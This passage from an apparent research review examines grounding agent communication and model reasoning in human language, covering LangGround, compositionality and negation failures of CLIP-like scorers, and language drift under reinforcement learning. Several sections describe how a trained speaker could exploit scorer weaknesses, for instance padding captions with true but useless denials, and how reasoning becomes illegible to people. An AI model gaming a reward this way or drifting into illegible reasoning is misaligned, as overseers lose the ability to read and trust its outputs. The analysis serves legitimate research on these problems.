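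Toquebiau and colleagues then formed teams of four agents drawn from one to four separate training runs, with 25,000 episodes for each combination. Success fell clearly for agents with learned codes, including the autoencoder agents. It fell only moderately for the language-trained agents, which remained the best in every combination. We would expect this result if a reconstructable code works only among agents that trained together. But all the language-trained teams had learned from the same oracle, and some of the losses may come from different hunting habits rather than different codes.

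In a final test, the researchers put agents in an empty grid and inserted messages reporting prey in a given direction. The agents generally became more likely to move that way. The effect of "west" was less clear because these agents already favoured moving left. The results suggest that a person could direct the agents, but the test had no human participants.

### Imitating the messages of GPT-4

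Hand-written rules are practical for a hunt with six words, but not for complicated teamwork. *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024) replaces the rules with examples from a language model. Its method, LangGround, starts with GPT-4 agents that play a text version of the task and talk to each other. This produces a dataset that pairs the agents' observations and actions with the sentences they sent. A separate model turns each sentence into a vector of 256 numbers.

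Smaller agents then learn the task by reinforcement learning and send vectors of the same size. Their loss is

L = L_RL + λ Σ [ 1 − cos(c, e(o, a)) ]

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, c is the agent's message, and e(o, a) is the vector of a sentence GPT-4 sent after the same observation o and action a. Situations missing from the examples add no useful training signal to the second term. The weight λ was 1 in the hunts and 10 in a search-and-rescue task.

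The hunts had three predators and one stationary prey on a 5-by-5 grid. Predators could see neighbouring squares in one version but only their own square in the other. In the search-and-rescue task, three agents looked for five bombs in five rooms. Each bomb needed one to three cuts with coloured cutters in the right order, and each agent carried cutters in only two of the three colours.

Li and colleagues found that these weights did not hurt task performance. LangGround roughly matched the autoencoder in both hunts and finished search and rescue in fewer steps than any other learned method, although each result rests on only three training runs. When λ was too high, however, the agents failed to learn a good policy. When Du and colleagues raised their alignment weight from 0.5 to 1, the blind hunt lengthened from 9.62 to 10.21 steps, but search and rescue shortened from 21.55 to 20.85.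 Whether staying close to English hurts performance therefore depends on the task, and at moderate weights it can help.

LangGround translates a message by finding the GPT-4 sentence with the most similar vector, so the output is fluent English whatever the agent sent, but it may not be accurate. Li and colleagues trained agents without ever placing the prey in four of the grid's squares, then tested them with the prey there. The messages stayed close to GPT-4's, with similarities of about 0.8, but the example for a prey at (1,1) was "Moving up to converge on prey location at (1,0) for capture". A wrong digit barely changes a sentence vector, although it sends a teammate to the wrong square.

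The agents can extend the language somewhat beyond their examples, but not far, so the share of situations with examples also matters. On a 10-by-10 grid, similarity in the situations without examples was 0.667 when 75% of situations had examples and 0.188 when 25% did.

Li and colleagues tested how trained agents work with an unfamiliar partner by putting two of them in a team with one GPT-4 agent. The table shows the average number of steps over 24 episodes.

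| Team | Hunt with some vision | Blind hunt | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4 agents | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| Two LangGround agents and GPT-4 | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Two autoencoder agents and GPT-4 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Two agents without messages and GPT-4 | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

LangGround did better than the autoencoder in the hunts and worse in search and rescue, but results varied too much between episodes for any of these differences to be conclusive. Still, in search and rescue, which depends most on communication, the English-like messages showed no advantage over the autoencoder's, which Li and colleagues themselves treat as random to GPT-4. They suggest that harder tasks push messages towards usefulness within the team and away from English. Du and colleagues' agents needed 18.7 steps with a GPT-4 partner, against 20.3 for the autoencoder in their own tests,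 but that gap is also within the noise.

GPT-4 is also an easy unfamiliar partner to test with, since it wrote the training messages. A person might phrase things quite differently. In *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) addressed the listener's side of this problem by training an encoder on varied messages from language-model agents. Reinforcement-learning agents that used the encoder could interpret phrasings they had never encountered.

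### What a faithful description leaves out

Suppose Alpha finds a bomb in the search-and-rescue task that needs a red, a green and a blue cut. Alpha has red and green cutters, and Bravo and Charlie both have blue ones. A perfect description of Alpha's observation gives the room and the three colours, but after receiving it, both teammates might come, or neither. "Bravo, bring the blue cutter" would make clear who should come, but it doesn't describe anything Alpha sees.

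Most of the experiments don't test whether agents can say such things.

| Experiment | What a partner needs to know | Test of plans or requests |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | The other agent's picture, whether a door is open, where the goal is | None |
| Lo and colleagues | In the hardest hunt, where teammates are and what they are doing | Indirect, through success in the hunt |
| Toquebiau and colleagues | Where prey, gems and landmarks are | None, and the vocabulary has no words for them |
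| Li and colleagues, Du and colleagues | In search and rescue, what each bomb needs and who will deal with it | Indirect, through the number of steps |

The autoencoder agents couldn't have sent a plan, because their messages depend only on the image features, and the memory and choice of action come later in the network. This didn't seem to lower their performance in these tasks, since agents that broadcast their policy network's full internal state did no better. It would probably be a disadvantage in the harder hunt of Lo and colleagues, where four predators that can't see each other must surround a prey on all four sides. Contrastive messages did best there, but the results varied widely between runs, and a higher success rate doesn't show that the messages contained intended moves.

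GPT-4's messages include requests, such as "Bravo; please move to Room 3", so LangGround's agents have suitable examples to imitate. However, LangGround selects the example for its loss by the sender's observation and action, while a good request also depends on the rest of the team. If GPT-4 asked for Bravo in half of the matching situations and Charlie in the other half, the loss would be lowest for a vector midway between the two requests. Li and colleagues leave beliefs, intentions and requests to future work, and suggest consulting a language model live during training.

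In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) design messages around what the receiver is missing. A language model writes a program that decides which parts of each agent's observations to send to whom. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the state of the whole game from each receiver's own observations and the messages it has received. The language model revises the program twice, first to fill in facts that receivers can't recover, and then to even out differences between agents. In a StarCraft task where one unit can see the enemy and the others must attack at the same moment, this gave more accurate and more even estimates of the enemy's position. The method covers facts a partner needs, but the decoder reconstructs only the current state of the game, so the test doesn't favour messages about plans or requests.

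Other methods use messages to convey information about the future. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), an agent imagines its next steps and sends a compressed version of them. *IntNet* (2026), on cooperative driving, has agents first share their observations and then what they expect to observe over the next several steps. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), Pina, De Silva and Artaud train messages to reduce uncertainty about future states. All three aim at coordination, not at preserving human word meanings. *Grounded Communication Policies in Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a doctoral proposal, argues for a separate communication policy that builds shared understanding before and during a task.

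Anchoring plans and requests in English would need different checks from the ones that work for descriptions. A plan is true or false only of what the sender does next, so a frozen reader trained on English could predict the sender's actions from the message, and the loss could penalise wrong predictions. A request is neither true nor false, so the closest equivalent is to give it to a frozen listener trained on ordinary English and measure whether the listener's response helps the team. This carries the usual risk that the speaker learns to exploit the listener's mistakes.

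## Negation, word order and words that pictures do not show

Plans and requests are hard to anchor because they don't describe anything an agent can see. But frozen image–text scorers also miss differences that are obvious in a picture, such as which of two animals is chasing the other. Some words, like "yesterday" and "because", have so little to do with how a scene looks that their meanings could drift even with a perfect scorer. The reasoning that language models write is full of such words and usually has no accompanying picture.

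### The same words in a different order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests word order with 400 pairs of pictures. Each pair has two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A scorer rates all four combinations of picture and caption. The text score is the share of pairs in which each picture gets a higher rating with its own caption than with the other one. The image score is the share in which each caption gets a higher rating with its own picture than with the other one. The group score is the share of pairs that meet both conditions.

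| Rated by | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Random numbers | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| VSE++ trained on Flickr30k | 20.0% | 5.0% | 2.75% |

Lee and colleagues used VSE++ trained on Flickr30k in the translation game, so their retrieval reward probably did little to preserve word order. They counted the human words that the speaker reproduced, but this count ignored order, so it couldn't have shown this.

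Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built a much larger benchmark, ARO, in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. One item shows a horse eating grass, and the model must choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The captioner BLIP gave the second caption a probability of 81%. Across all the items about relations, CLIP chose correctly 63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

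Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the problem to training. CLIP learned by matching captions with pictures, and a batch of captioned web pictures seldom includes two captions that differ only in word order. When they shuffled the words in the captions of an ordinary retrieval test, most models lost little accuracy. A retrieval reward with random distractors is based on the same task, so it gives the speaker equally little reason to keep its words in order.

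Adding captions with swapped words to CLIP's training raised its score on ARO's relation test from 63% to 81%. But a model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without using the picture, and Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, cite earlier work that found such clues in ARO's wrong captions. Winoground is harder to pass without the pictures, because each caption is true of one of them. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports relatively small gains on Winoground from a different retraining method.

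The best models now score far higher than the best of 2022, but scorers built like CLIP do not. Anudeep and Poddar tested five versions of CLIP and its relative SigLIP and found group scores between 7% and 12%. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, got 62.8% from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which processes the picture and the sentence together. The score rose to 66.0% when the model first picked out the caption's relations that were relevant to the picture. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, got 69.75% from GPT-4.1. That model dates from April 2025, so newer ones probably score higher.

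The weakness comes partly from how CLIP represents text. According to *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), the vector for a phrase is close to the sum of the vectors for its words, which doesn't depend on their order. The image encoder still contains much of the missing information. LLaVA, a generative model that uses detailed features from a CLIP encoder, reached a text score of 46.75% in tests by Anudeep and Poddar, compared with 28.25% for single vectors from the same type of encoder.

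### When the wrong sentence earns the same reward

Suppose the target shows a dog chasing a man and the distractor shows a man chasing a dog. If the scorer simply adds up word vectors, "dog chases man" and "man chases dog" have the same similarity with every picture:

s(m, x) = u(x) · Σ_w v(w)

Here u(x) is the picture's vector and v(w) is the vector of each word w in the message. The retrieval reward is therefore equal for both sentences, whatever the distractors are. Dividing by the length of the summed vector doesn't change this, because that length is also the same for both. A speaker and a jointly trained listener can swap the two sentences and still win every round. Adding a language model doesn't prevent this either, since it only mildly favours whichever sentence is more common in text.

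Real scorers are not perfectly additive, so we need to know how much protection is left. Winoground's group score makes the situation look worse than it is, because training compares the rewards of different messages for the same target. Call the pictures A and B and their true captions a and b. When A is the target and B the only distractor, the softmax reward is higher for the true caption exactly when

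s(a, A) − s(a, B) > s(b, A) − s(b, B)

This can hold even if the scorer picks the wrong picture, as in this made-up example:

| Message | Similarity with A (target) | Similarity with B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog chases man" (true of A) | 30.5 | 32.0 | −1.70 |
| "man chases dog" (true of B) | 30.0 | 32.2 | −2.31 |

Picture B has the higher similarity with both sentences, so the pair fails the group test, even though the true sentence still scores higher than the false one. Such failures are common. Anudeep and Poddar raised CLIP's group score from 9% to 31% by removing from each picture's vector what the two captions have in common. This did not change which caption CLIP chose for any picture.

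They also report, for a different purpose, how often the inequality above holds. It holds for 64.5 to 70% of pairs with the five CLIP and SigLIP scorers, whereas random scores would give 50%. The condition is the same when B is the target, so in the other 30 to 35.5% of pairs the wrong sentence earns the higher reward for both pictures, and the anchor pushes the speaker towards the exchange.

A speaker that reversed subject and object everywhere would still be penalised on average. If all the margins were the same size and 65% of them favoured English word order, the average penalty would be 30% of the penalty from a scorer that was always right. But a neural speaker could learn the wrong order only where the scorer is wrong, for example reversing "chase" while keeping the right order for "carry".

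Unrelated distractors give even weaker protection. Both sentences have roughly the same similarity to an unrelated picture, such as one of a kitchen, so the comparison depends on which sentence scores higher with the target alone. The five scorers ranked the sentences correctly for both pictures in 28 to 37% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

Zhu and colleagues propose the same inequality as a fairer way to score Winoground, and GPT-4.1 satisfies it for 91.4% of pairs. They describe this as the first result above the human score of 85.5%, but the human score comes from the stricter group test, where guessing succeeds 16.7% of the time instead of 50%. The 91.4% figure is still the relevant measure of how well GPT-4.1 could supply a retrieval reward, at least for human-written sentences.

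The computation a generative scorer needs is a serious obstacle to using one. CLIP can encode a message once and compare it with 100 stored picture vectors, while a generative scorer has to process the message again with each picture. *BEiTScore* (2026) presents a smaller scorer that also processes picture and caption together. It beats the encoder-based models from the original Winoground study and might be a workable compromise.

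Word order also matters for colours. The frozen scorer in the red-and-blue example worked because each picture contained one ball. If a picture shows a red ball and a blue cube, the correct caption has the same words as the wrong caption "a blue ball and a red cube". *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a group score of 2.0% for CLIP on colours, well below chance. Matching parts of the caption with parts of the picture raised the colour score to 75.6%, but scores for size, material and quantity stayed below chance. The game would therefore need many pictures that show only one of the two colours for an ordinary CLIP scorer to protect the meanings of "red" and "blue".

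### Saying what is absent

Negation is a worse problem, because CLIP often rates false captions above true ones. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) built NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples, in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. In its multiple-choice part, a model must pick the true caption from four. For one picture, CLIP chose "No tennis racket is present in this image" over the correct answer, "A car is not included in this image".

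None of the CLIP-type models scored above 39%, where guessing gives 25%. On one set of pictures, CLIP chose the correct caption 82% of the time when that caption named something in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it said something was absent. The second score is well below chance because CLIP largely ignores the word "no". For a picture of a tennis racket, it scores "no tennis racket" almost as high as "tennis racket", and higher than the true caption "no car".

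Training on these ratings penalizes a speaker for true denials. "A beach with no people" mentions people, which lowers its similarity to a picture of an empty beach, so the speaker gets a higher rating for "a beach". For a picture of a crowded beach, it can falsely write "no people" and lose little. A pair of agents could come to use "no" as a filler, or even to point something out, and the retrieval reward would not prevent it.

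Larger CLIP models were no better. Retraining on tens of millions of synthetic captions, many with negations, raised multiple-choice accuracy from 39.2% to 54.4%. A version of this training also raised retrieval with negated queries from 48.0% to 57.8%. Retraining on the original captions of the same pictures raised it to 54.5%, so only about a third of the gain came from learning about negation.

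CLIP's text encoder may not need to learn much to handle negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that the encoder already represents negation, but too weakly to affect the result, and that shifting its internal vectors in the right direction helps. The paper also argues that the usual tests of negation are unreliable. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 generative models, which also struggled with negation, and found that performance first fell and then rose as model size increased.

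*Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports the largest improvement. Its method splits a caption into affirmed and denied parts, matches the affirmed part to the image as usual, and lowers the score if the denied object seems to be present. NegBench has two sets of multiple-choice questions about photographs. With one version of CLIP, the method raised accuracy from 24.8% to 82.4% on one set and from 27.6% to 93.0% on the other.

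The method would need changes before it could serve as a reward. Its best results come from using the competing captions to interpret the evidence, but a speaker in training has only its own message. The method also raises a caption's score when there is little sign of an object the caption says is absent. A speaker could exploit this by adding "no giraffe and no toaster" to every caption, which would usually be true but useless. Comparing the target with distractor pictures would cancel only part of the bonus, because the bonus is larger for pictures that match the rest of the caption. Finally, the method checks whether objects are present, which isn't enough to tell whether a caption like "a skier not looking at the camera" is true.

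### Words that leave no trace in a picture

Better scorers can solve these problems, because the pictures contain the answer. They can't help with a word that the picture has no bearing on. Let r be the rest of the message, and let w and w′ be two words that could complete it. If the picture x is equally likely to go with either word, then

log p(x | r, w) = log p(x | r, w′)

and the speaker can exchange the two words without affecting the reward, even with a perfect scorer. A photograph of a man at a station fits "he is leaving because his sister called" and "he is leaving although his sister called" equally well.

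A photograph can show what most abstract words mean, but only indirectly. The last column lists other evidence that could check their use.

| Words | What a photograph might show | What could check them |
|---|---|---|
| "after", "yesterday" | A wet street after rain | Video, or a log with dates |
| "because" | A ball next to a broken window | A simulator that repeats the event without the ball |
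| "wants to", "is trying to" | Posture and direction of gaze | What the person or agent does next |
| "promise" | A handshake | Later behaviour, over many cases |
| "the", "of", "to" | Almost nothing | A frozen translator or language model |

The indirect evidence can also do harm. If "promise" often occurs in captions of handshakes, a retrieval reward reinforces the speaker's use of it whenever two people shake hands. The same kind of association turned "dolphin" into a word for the sea. The speaker will probably also stop using abstract words, since they take up space and seldom help to find the picture. In the experiment by Dessì and colleagues, words like "forest" and "dress" replaced "time" and "style".

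A further difficulty with "promise" is that a broken promise is still a promise, so no single observation can show that the speaker used the word wrongly. At best, someone could check whether the speaker usually keeps its promises and whether its partners are right to rely on it.

### What pictures add to word learning

Research on how models first learn words points to a similar division. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, found that pictures help neural networks learn some aspects of word meaning when there is little text. With enough text, networks trained without pictures caught up or did better. Even with little text, the benefit depended on limiting how much the networks could learn from surrounding words, because current training methods are poor at combining the two sources. *Language with Vision* (2022) also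 found that pictures improved word vectors built from small collections of text.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people and language models represent about 4,400 words. The match was closest for properties that don't depend on the senses, weaker for sensory ones, and weakest for those involving bodily movement. Models also trained on pictures were closer to people on visual properties. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives emotion as an example of what models can learn from language alone.

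This is fairly encouraging for preventing drift, because the words that pictures protect least are roughly the ones that models learn well from text. A text-based anchor should therefore work best where a picture scorer is useless. But models don't fully match people on abstract words either. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of concepts, and found large differences between people and 21 language models on abstract ones. The two results are compatible, since a model can give a word the right rating for pleasantness and still describe it in ways that people wouldn't.

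### Knowing a meaning and losing it anyway

*The Grounding Gap* cites work showing that large text models recover part of the structure of human colour perception from text alone. This gives some support to the objection that modern agents don't need pictures to learn what colours look like. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) explains such successes by arguing that people built their experience of the world into what they wrote, and that the models get it from that text.

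But a speaker that knows a word's meaning may still lose no reward for changing it. A speaker that has learned English perfectly starts training with a high probability of saying "red" for red things. After that, only the reward raises or lowers that probability. If "blue" gets as much reward as "red" for the same ball, the reward won't correct a speaker that shifts to "blue" after a few lucky rounds. GPT-4o, already fluent in English, invented a private language when Carmeli and colleagues asked it to.

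Prior knowledge still helps because it starts the agents close to English. In the button game, both agents kept using English if they started above one half. To resist drift later in training, the knowledge has to be stored in something that training doesn't change, such as the frozen copy of the speaker that Lee and colleagues could have used in the translation game. A frozen copy would be a better anchor than a picture for most of the words in the table above.

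### Reasoning with nothing to look at

Sullivan and Koller give an example of the style that users call "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge, and no photograph could show whether a model has used "land" correctly here.

Their experiments with school mathematics use text of this kind. In one worked solution, Sarah spends $12 on notebooks and $4 on pens, for a total of $16. If a model swapped "notebooks" and "pens", the working would be false, but the answer would still be 16 and the reward would still be 1. Their legibility test probably also misses some changes of meaning, because the models that predict the answer from the working would predict 16 either way.

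With that limitation, the results suggest that unfamiliar tasks cause more drift. In the next table, "Before" counts a correct answer even if the model failed to stop after giving it. The last column compares legibility after the two kinds of training. A negative number means the working was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation.

| Model | Accuracy before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation | Difference in legibility |
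|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

About two-thirds of Qwen's measured gain came from learning to stop after the answer, so it had little need to find new ways of reasoning. Llama and Gemma had to learn far more. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. The gap remained when they compared versions of each model with similar accuracy, so differences in accuracy do not explain it. But the three models may differ in many ways besides their familiarity with the task, and training one model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks would be a better test. Imitating solutions written for people to read may also have made the models' working clearer, which could account for some of the gap.

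### What the theorems measure

Sullivan and Koller define drift as a KL divergence, averaged over prompts x:

LD(π) = average over x of KL(P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))

P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, and π is the model's. Nobody can compute P, so the experiments use legibility instead. The three theorems use this definition to show that rewarding only the final answer sets no limit on drift, that imitating a fixed set of texts limits it, and that any cap on drift lowers the best possible reward. These results concern what is mathematically possible, and the limit under imitation can still be high, especially if the texts are unlike ordinary language.

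This definition puts the human distribution first, so the measure is large when the model no longer writes things that people would write. The KL penalties in the communication games put the model's distribution first, so they are large when the model writes things that people wouldn't. One can be large while the other is small. Suppose people have 100 equally likely ways to write a solution, and write a certain string of gibberish with probability 10⁻⁴⁰.

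| Model | Human distribution first | Model's distribution first |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the gibberish half the time, otherwise writes like people | 0.69 | about 45 |
| Writes the same good solution nearly every time | grows without limit | about 4.6 |

By the theorems' definition, drift is small for the model that writes gibberish half the time and very large for the one that always writes the same good English, though most people would say the first had drifted more.

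The choice of direction also matters for the claim that limiting drift limits reward. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time, and a model differs from them only in how often it is right, so its reasoning for each answer is exactly what people would write. Under Sullivan and Koller's definition, the model's drift is 0.31 if it is right 90% of the time, 1.18 at 99% and 2.09 at 99.9%. If it is always right, its drift is infinite, even though every sentence it writes is ordinary English. The theorem is correct, but in this example a cap of 1.18 lowers the highest possible accuracy by only one percentage point.

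When the model's distribution comes first, the same perfect model has a drift of −log 0.6, or about 0.51. A cap above 0.51 therefore no longer lowers the best possible reward, though a tighter one still can.

Sullivan and Koller recognise that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers. They argue that this is still drift in meaning, using the example of a problem that people usually get wrong. If a model keeps writing people's faulty reasoning but follows it with correct answers, they say, the reasoning must have come to mean something else. That is a fair point about such a model, but their measure would also find drift in a model that wrote, in plain English, correct reasoning that few people would have thought of.

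The theorems exclude multimodal models, so they don't cover grounding losses directly. But a retrieval reward would not limit drift as the theorems define it. If the scorer rates two messages equally, a model can move nearly all of its probability from one to the other without losing reward, and the drift measure grows without limit as it does so.

### Constraints that raise the score

Constraints improved German translation and, at some settings, helped teams of agents finish search-and-rescue tasks faster. The theorem allows this, because training usually stops well short of the best possible reward. We can write

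reward after training = best reward the constraint allows − shortfall of the training

A constraint can't raise the best possible score, but it can bring training closer to it. Suppose the best unconstrained policy would score 100 and training reaches 75. With a constraint, the best policy might score only 97, but training might reach 85 because the agents waste less time on messages that nobody understands.

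If this is right, the benefit should shrink as training gets better at finding good policies. The most relevant evidence from a large model comes from DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning and tended to mix English and Chinese. Sullivan and Koller note that a penalty for mixing languages made its reasoning more readable but lowered its performance. This fits the prediction, but bilingual people also mix languages, so it isn't clear that the penalty was preventing drift. Sullivan and Koller also cite a study in which removing the illegible parts of reasoning models' output made the models considerably less accurate. The illegible text evidently helped the models, which again suggests that a constraint would lower performance.

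Longer training doesn't always close the gap. When Lin and colleagues let the task reward shape messages that had come from an autoencoder, performance suffered, and training for up to a million iterations didn't fix it. Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested their claim about reward in an experiment. One test would be to train the same model under several caps on drift for increasing lengths of time and check whether the loosely constrained versions eventually overtake the others.
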